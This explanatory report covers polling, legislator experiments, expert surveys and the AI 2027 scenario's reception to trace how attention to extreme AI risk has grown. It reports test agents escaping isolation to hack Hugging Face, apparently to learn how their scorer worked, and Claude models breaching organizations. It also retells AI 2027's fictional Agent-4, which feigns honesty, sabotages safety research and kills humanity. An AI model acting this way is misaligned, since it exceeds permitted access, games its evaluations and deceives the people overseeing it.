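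The form of the question matters even more. In mid-May 2026, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Two weeks later, The Argument found that 6% put AI among their top two issues. The difference doesn't necessarily mean voters changed their minds, because the Fox question let them call AI regulation urgent without choosing it over other issues.

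Ranks also depend on the length of the list. In early 2026, AI came 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling, although it had gained more importance in a year than any other issue. In the autumn, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) put it 11th of 16, with 44% of voters calling it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. The two ranks can't be compared directly, because Pew's list was less than half as long. AI's exact place on Pew's list also means little, because abortion, gun policy and the size of government were all within two points of it.

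Other autumn polls vary as much. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and gasoline prices in a September poll by Emerson. It also describes an open-ended Pew question on which only 9% of voters gave the second most common answer, government ethics, so AI can't have scored more than 9% when voters had to think of it themselves. In an AP-NORC survey published just before the November elections, living costs also ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

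Differences between the two American parties again show that fear of AI has little to do with the priority voters give it. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported a poll taken around 1 March in which 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were more concerned than average, at 58%. But when Pew asked about the midterms, 34% of those backing Republican candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of those backing Democrats. The polls were taken seven months apart, and some Democrats may also have been thinking of President Trump's handling of AI, which two thirds of Americans disapproved of in the AP-NORC poll.

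Voters have stronger feelings about data centers than about AI itself. Pew found that 61% dislike political leaders who support data centers near them, and only 8% like such leaders. Each data center has a specific location and involves a planning decision, so voters who object to one can tell who is responsible.

Congressional staff seem to have judged accurately how high a priority AI is for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% included AI or data centers.

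### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. It asks them to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who includes AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk from AI. An answer of "technology" alone is too vague to count. Each survey had about 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

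Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* extends the series to August 2026. The last column below shows the 95% margin of error for each change.

| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Margin of error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
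| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margins depend on the sample sizes. The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 300 people, that is about 2.5 points for a share of 24% and 2.7 for a share of 34%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.7²), or about 3.7 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.2 points. The ten-point rise exceeds this, so chance in who took part is unlikely to explain all of it. The true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

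The post's title also says that "the curve is steepening", but the evidence for this is weaker. The share grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month, but with samples this small, its margin of error is about 1.1 points. The post calls the claim speculative and notes how few surveys there are.

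The surveys also have sources of error besides sampling. Prolific users volunteer for online studies, and they may follow AI more closely than other Americans. If they always have, the levels are too high but the trend could still be right. If the website has attracted more people who work with AI, that could explain part of the trend. In a post on the December survey, Otto called the method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. He did not think the 24% was very meaningful by itself, and the August post repeats the warning for the 34%.

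"Aware" is an imprecise label for what the question measures. Someone who knows the arguments about AI well would count as unaware if they thought nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid were all more likely causes of extinction, while a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could name AI third and count as aware. The series is better evidence that more people connect AI with extinction than that more people expect it.

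The most famous warning, the extinction statement of May 2023, came between the second and third surveys, as did the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. The share rose by three points between those surveys, which is well within the margin of error. This is not a clear change, though the surveys could have missed a real rise of up to about eight points.

### Searches after warnings and after deaths

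Web searches indicate whether people sought more information. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but had risen from a very low base. The Bletchley Park summit had little effect on them.

"AI suicide" rose after reports of three deaths linked to chatbots: a man in Belgium in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida in 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California in August 2025. The last increase was large and sudden. "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through all the earlier warnings, rose at the same time. "AI extinction" also rose slightly, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the news about suicides.

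This is some evidence that an event with a victim draws more attention than a warning, and that the attention can carry over to regulation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many more people used chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so a story about a chatbot concerned more people. Someone who had just read the extinction statement might also have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI risk" instead. Google Trends scales every line on a chart to the busiest moment rather than giving counts, so a phrase can look flat because another was searched far more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

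### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

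These incidents came closer to the extreme scenarios than anything the public had seen before, so they could show whether a real event changes opinion where warnings had not. But few pollsters asked the same question before and after the incidents.

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before any agent escaped. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 60% of voters in January thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and Blue Rose Research put the figure at 57% in early 2026. In the autumn, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. That is four points higher than the Fox result, but the Fox poll alone has a margin of error of three points and the questions differ, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion.

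Poll results about control of AI are more striking, but they are weaker evidence of what people expect to happen. In March, 52% of voters were very concerned that AI would take control of humans, and in the autumn about 80% of adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A person who considers a takeover impossible can still want the government to prevent one.

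A question's wording can change poll answers more than most events do. When Blue Rose Research polled Americans, 18% said they were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44% said they were optimistic about "the future development" of AI.

Gallup did repeat a question, and Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. The rise suggests that something broader also contributed, such as better AI tools at the office or news of layoffs, since runaway agents that hack a website are not an obvious reason to fear for one's job.

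The August post offers a personal impression that the Observatory's ten-point rise came from faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer". Most participants in the dial groups that Engagious ran in August had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, which limits how much it could have contributed to the rise by then. The attack could still be a cause, because a ten-point rise requires only one person in ten to change their answer.

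### What repeated polls can show about cause

Two polls with the same wording and the same kind of sample can show that opinion changed, but not which of the events between them changed it. The eight months before August 2026 included new models, fights over data centers and the start of an election campaign, as well as the incidents.

More frequent polls would help show whether the incidents caused the increase. If the Observatory had asked its question every week, and the share had stayed at 24% until mid-July and then reached 33% by the end of the month, the incidents would be the obvious explanation. They would not be if the share had risen by about a point a month since January. The two existing surveys are equally consistent with either pattern. Asking people whether they had heard of the attack would help less than it might seem, because those who follow such news were probably more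 worried to begin with.

Even weekly polls could not fully separate the effects of events from the effects of framing, because people learn of most events through someone's account of them. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that his warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, and that members of Congress from both parties responded. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, had given similar warnings for years. Axios thinks Coxon's drew more attention because of its tone and timing.

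If so, the incidents helped the warning spread. An extreme message that had attracted limited attention in calmer times spread very widely two months after a real attack. This reading is plausible, but it rests on one case, and the message may also have spread because a resignation makes a better news story than an interview. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. In Pew's autumn figures, which came after these events, AI was still 40 points behind the economy as a priority. Pew gives no earlier figure for AI on the same question, so its data doesn't show whether the summer's events raised AI's priority.

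Jain expects a larger event to change that. He draws a comparison with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The comparison has limits, since that decision changed the law for millions of people at once and voters knew which party had wanted it, while the Hugging Face attack changed almost nobody's daily life. Such attention can also fade. By autumn 2026, abortion mattered considerably less to Democratic voters than it had four years earlier, and among all voters it was just two points above AI.

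## Experiments and surveys with legislators and officials

Legislators and officials decide which AI risks get hearings, money and rules, so their attention affects policy more directly than the average voter's does. It is also harder to study, because they are few and busy and most of them ignore questionnaires. In the largest experiment, stories about AI attracted American state legislators' attention about as well as expert information did. In surveys, officials have mostly reported worrying about immediate harms, but many national security specialists questioned in 2026 also worried about losing control of AI.

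### Six emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe a field experiment, one run on people in their ordinary work who usually don't know that anyone is studying them. In late 2021, together with a think tank that specializes in AI, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two frames, as Schiff and Schiff later explained for general readers:

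| Content | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Growing rivalry between the United States and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Facts and a fact sheet on AI's economic and geopolitical effects | Facts and a fact sheet on AI's social and ethical effects |
| Background only (control) | A description of the think tank and a link to its website | The same |

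All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff measured whether offices clicked on links to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than the background email, and emails with a narrative got 34% more. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had engaged with the background email (a made-up figure), 6.4% would have engaged with the expert information and 6.7% with the narrative.

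Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives are as effective as expert information. With about 2,400 offices for each kind of content and the made-up rates above, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either. The result is still evidence against the belief that lawmakers respond mainly to facts on technical subjects.

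The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret because the background email linked to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet about AI. Part of the roughly 30% rise may only mean that offices would rather read about AI than look at an organization's home page.

Offices engaged as much with the ethics emails as with the competition emails, regardless of the legislator's party. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than those in legislatures that meet for only a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI also engaged much more than those in states that had.

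### From a story to a scenario

Scenarios are narratives too, so the experiment is somewhat encouraging for people who write them. But both stories were about the present. The United States and China were already competing, and police had already arrested Williams. Nobody received a scenario of moderate or rapid progress, and a memo from 2030 may seem like fiction to a legislator in a way that an arrest does not. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was probably more of a novelty to state legislators.

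A click may also come from an aide. The higher engagement in well-staffed legislatures is consistent with aides doing much of the reading, although those legislatures may just have more time for new subjects. An aide's interest can matter, since aides brief their employers and help to draft bills. However, clicking a link or spending an hour at a webinar takes much less commitment than holding a hearing or casting a vote.

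Who tells the story may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often if the sender told a story about their own experience with substance use or their reasons for studying it. A scientist writing about AI in 2030 has no experience of that year to describe, but can explain what made them start to worry about AI. If the result carries over, that account might attract more attention from legislators than the scenario itself.

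### When the frame changes the vote

The choice of frame did not affect clicks, but it seems to matter when legislators vote. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, followed four efforts to regulate AI in American states between 2019 and 2022.

A 2019 bill in Idaho dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called the bias "a theoretical potential problem", unlike the real unfairness of the existing bail system. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency instead, saying nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

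The other cases followed a similar pattern. An Illinois bill that required employers to tell applicants about AI analysis of their interviews won support from both parties in 2019. A group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. A Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but a bill on facial recognition, in which discrimination was one concern among several, won some Republican votes a year later.

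Jacobson and colleagues conclude that politicians cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new than on one that is part of an old dispute between the parties. By that reasoning, loss of control should divide the parties less than discrimination does. But the cases are weak evidence about framing alone, because the bills' contents changed along with the arguments for them. Idaho's legislators heard a different description of the problem, but they were also voting for a milder law.

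The frame may also affect what politicians say in public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tracked how the American public and federal policymakers framed AI over time, and tested whether public discussion predicted what policymakers talked about later. It did for AI's economic side but not for ethics. This doesn't prove that the public influenced policymakers, because the same events could have prompted both groups at different speeds. If the influence is real, an office may be willing to open an email about ethics but still see little advantage in raising the subject.

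### What officials feared in 2022 and 2023

After the email experiment, the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, or about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called its benefits tremendous and its risks manageable. Most (65%) wanted to start regulating AI immediately. Privacy legislation was the most popular measure, with 64% in favour. "Social and ethical risks" could cover anything from a biased hiring tool to a catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether any of these legislators had extreme outcomes in mind.

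*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) asked about particular harms. It surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The figures below combine both years.

| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Share of local officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
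| Less secure data | 64% |
| Worse mental health | 63% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

The shares of officials who expected each harm don't show which harm they thought most important. The item closest to an extreme outcome was a war between great powers, and 24% answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect its probability. Only the questions about international conflicts received more "don't know" answers.

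Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. This shift is far too large to be explained by chance in who responded. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared between the two surveys, and the extinction statement came out while the second was under way, so officials could have been reacting to the technology, the warnings or both.

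These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Of the local officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a newer and much smaller poll of 40 Ohio state legislators, most of whom used AI in their own work. Only about four of them (10%) saw AI primarily in terms of job displacement. Messages about jobs did best in campaigners' tests with the public, so these legislators may be less receptive to them than their voters are, though a sample of 40 people in one state is too limited to establish this.

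### National security specialists on losing control

In the most detailed recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security specialists directly about extreme outcomes. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were working or had worked in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

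Respondents ranked misuse of AI by adversaries as the leading threat, with 72% placing it in their top three, and automated disinformation second. But 87% also saw at least a 10% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, but for a far more demanding definition.

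Respondents distinguished loss of control from mass death. While 87% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed ten million people or more. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% of the sample gave loss of control a 10% chance or higher but gave such a catastrophe less than 5%. An official who hears "loss of control" may therefore picture something much less severe than extinction.

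The survey's most striking result is that 61% of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% and is willing to accept 1% would count towards the 61%, even though that person finds the risk tolerable.

The sample is also unusual because more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, supported the survey, and according to the survey's foreword, every finding rests on the assumption that AI could be "extraordinarily powerful". People who doubt that may have been less willing to answer more than 70 questions on the subject. The results are good evidence that experienced officials can take extreme outcomes seriously while ranking misuse higher, but they don't show how common such views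 are across government.

### What members of Congress say

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys about extinction, so their public statements are the nearest substitute. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, while far more discussed AI in terms of competition with China.

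Members who took AGI seriously worried about different things. Of the 21 listed in the post, the author describes seven as concerned mainly or only about losing a race to China. They appeared to accept rapid progress as a real possibility and concluded that America should move faster. Others on the list feared human extinction. Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one in a thousand chance deserves attention, because "one in a 1000 happens". The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, although the author calls the overall pattern noisy.

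The scores are rough, as the author admits. Representative Eric Burlison is on the list, but he is quoted calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which would fit a moderate-progress scenario equally well. Politicians also say in public what they think is worth saying, which may differ from what they believe.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, gave senators narratives about AI's past, present and future. This gives companies a good opportunity to choose which scenarios senators hear, but the effect may depend on the listener. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators placed much more importance on listening to private companies than Democratic legislators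 did.

Members still raise immediate concerns when they speak for themselves. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari brought up AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. The Institute for Family Studies reports in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, but that preference is weak evidence of which dangers they had in mind.

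The January count is probably out of date. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) was reporting new proposals from both parties and growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. LaCasse links that concern to the summer's cyber incidents. Legislators may have needed a real event, rather than a better description of a future one, to take the danger seriously.

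### Briefing a parliament on extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, has taken the most extreme message about AI directly to British legislators. It began briefing them in September 2024 and asking them to support a statement on the risk of extinction, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. It now claims the support of more than 100 British lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that only about three employees worked directly on this outreach and that they started with no contacts in Parliament.

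The campaign has won time on the parliamentary agenda, which is scarcer than online attention. The House of Lords has since held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, against the development of superintelligence, though bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than ten of the 650 MPs have backed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency.

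These results show that a warning of extinction does not put off every legislator. They can't show that it works better than a milder message, because nobody sent a similar team to brief a comparable group of lawmakers about fraud or job losses. Those who agreed to a meeting may also have been worried already, and legislators were hearing warnings from sources other than ControlAI. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), the official record of a Lords debate that January, shows Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanking the group for help with his speech, then citing a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control.

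## AI 2027 and its reception among policymakers

Whereas ControlAI briefed British legislators in person, *AI 2027* was published as a story on a website on 3 April 2025. Within two months, the US vice president said he had read it. Its authors have since graded their predictions, moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, and published a plan for avoiding the future they described. What followed publication is unusually well documented for an extreme scenario, although there is much clearer evidence of who read the story than of what it changed.

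### The plot

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI policy; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the draft to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and took comments from over 100 people.

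AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its systems let it improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system that programs better than any human. These copies make its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because writing code is just one part of research.

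Each system helps to build the next, and later that year the company comes to depend on one called Agent-4, which has learned the wrong goals. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks, and the company could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas, so it learned to seem honest everywhere else. Testers find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests that the copies had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work.

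A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while the leading Chinese company is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, which the government deploys throughout the military and the economy. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Most people prosper, but a few executives and officials hold power over everyone else.

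AI 2027 also forecasts political attention to AI. In its scenario, a demonstration and a leak prompt politicians and voters to act. In February 2027, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities after officials learn how well a new model can hack. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times, and 20% of Americans then call AI the country's most important problem.

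### The most likely year and the median year

Kokotajlo called AI 2027 a "scenario forecast" on a podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). He said it described the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real future would probably differ in many ways. He added that with unlimited time they would have written a range of scenarios.

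"Most likely" is easy to misunderstand here. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median year is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2027 or not at all.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while *AI 2027* was being written, according to Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. *AI 2027* also warns, in a box halfway through, that the last stretch of its story could go five times faster or slower. In the story, AI takes a year to go from doing an engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything, so it could actually take ten weeks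 or five years.

### Why readers took it for a prediction

Almost every chapter of *AI 2027* has a date for a title, and charts show the revenue and electricity use of OpenBrain, a fictional company that clearly resembles OpenAI. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, resembles DeepSeek. The plot includes a theft, a cover-up and a role for the vice president. These features probably helped the story reach a readership that *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts in the millions, although nobody has tested a version without them.

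Kokotajlo told Frazier that he made the scenario detailed because there were plenty of forecasts and definitions of AGI, but no concrete account of how everything would fit together. In workshops, he had seen people write down the advances they expected in the next few years and then put superintelligence 15 years later. Some of them realized that they couldn't explain what would take so long, and shortened their forecasts.

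Detail also makes it possible to check a scenario, which can't be done with a claim as vague as "AI will change everything". But it invites people to read the scenario as a prediction, partly through carelessness and partly because of how the scenario is presented. The website opens with "We predict" and includes an endorsement by Yoshua Bengio that calls the text a "scenario-type prediction". New York Times columnist Ross Douthat's May 2025 interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), had "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" as one of its headlines.

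### What Vance took from it

Later that month Douthat interviewed JD Vance, who said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and added that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

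One online critic concluded that AI 2027 had failed with its most important reader. The critic argued that officials take the scenario as a warning about China because an arms race drives the plot, the Chinese AI is dangerous in both endings, and only an American company ever builds a safe one. Winning the race and keeping AI safe then look like the same goal. Another reader replied that Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, and that by this standard it was a success for AI 2027 that the vice president did not dismiss a pause outright.

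The reply is right about the order of events. ChinaTalk's *Vance on China, Econ, and AI*, from his vice-presidential campaign, describes Vance as a strong supporter of subsidies for American chip factories who saw manufacturing as a matter of national security. A week before *AI 2027* appeared, a RAND Corporation researcher told senators that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon" for whichever country got it first, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But *AI 2027* could still have strengthened views that came before it. Vance's answer is also close to what OpenBrain's managers tell their safety team, that a pause would hand the lead to China. In the race ending, following that argument leads to human extinction. Vance repeated it as a reason to doubt a pause, so he either missed the point of the plot or thought the managers were right.

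One interview can't settle which. It would help to know what Vance thought about a pause before he read the story.

### A hearing about two races

At a hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025, Mark Beall testified that America was in two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it with less regulation and faster adoption. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation, and which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and possibly a treaty, if the two countries could verify it.

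In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall warned that confusing the two races "invites catastrophe". Distinguishing them lets a politician who wants to beat China worry about superintelligence without giving up that goal. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because the chips and models needed to win the first race also speed up the second.

Members of both parties on the committee heard this, and some Democrats went further. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi as saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe. He was preparing a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Transformer considered such a discussion unthinkable a few months earlier. The hearing shows that the subject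 of *AI 2027* had reached Congress, but not that the story brought it there, since Beall's opening statement does not mention the story.

### How the predictions turned out

In February 2026 the authors graded the part of the story set in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found some clear misses and one prediction that was too cautious:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
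|---|---|---|
| Best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence between roughly 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which pushed the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

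AI 2027's forecasters graded their own predictions, but they chose a strict method. They rejected a simple average of all the individual predictions, which would have given 75%, because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI can do. An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found reality only about a month behind, though it acknowledged that the first predictions were the easiest. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated company revenue.

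AI 2027 scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research. The whole plot depends on that speed-up, so the scenario could be right about revenue and data centers but wrong about superintelligence. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one author replied that the low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how useful AI had been at the start, rather than from slow progress since. The evidence was poor either way. In METR's randomized trial, early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers, while Anthropic's staff typically estimated that AI doubled their coding output.

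eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes a different criticism from the policy researcher Andrea Castagna, who doubts that anyone could simply drop a superintelligent computer into military and government structures that took decades to develop. Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 can't test this objection, because the scenario doesn't put AI in charge of the army until 2028.

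### The apocalypse postponed and brought forward

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. News websites in several countries covered the delay. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), Hungarian for "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed", joked that humanity's extermination no longer had a date. In Croatia, tportal published *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?").

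Romania's Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the new date for superintelligence was 2034, and repeated the view of Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, that *AI 2027* was fiction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually and not dramatically. Their website had shown Lifland's settings by default, and he expected slower progress than Kokotajlo, so reporters may have attributed Lifland's date to Kokotajlo. To reduce confusion, they changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

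The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their main reasons were faster growth in METR's measurements and the ability of new coding agents. An August update from the AI Futures Project brought the dates slightly closer. On 10 November the project published another update, whose title said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all".

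Other people were revising their forecasts at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi attributes these revisions to a new METR report and thinks some people overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, his opponent in the debate, put it at about 20%.

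### A plan for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". That label should prevent the confusion over the first scenario. In the new one, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it by ten years and check each other's compliance. Axios' *First look* describes companies in several countries building AI slowly and openly, sharing everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work.

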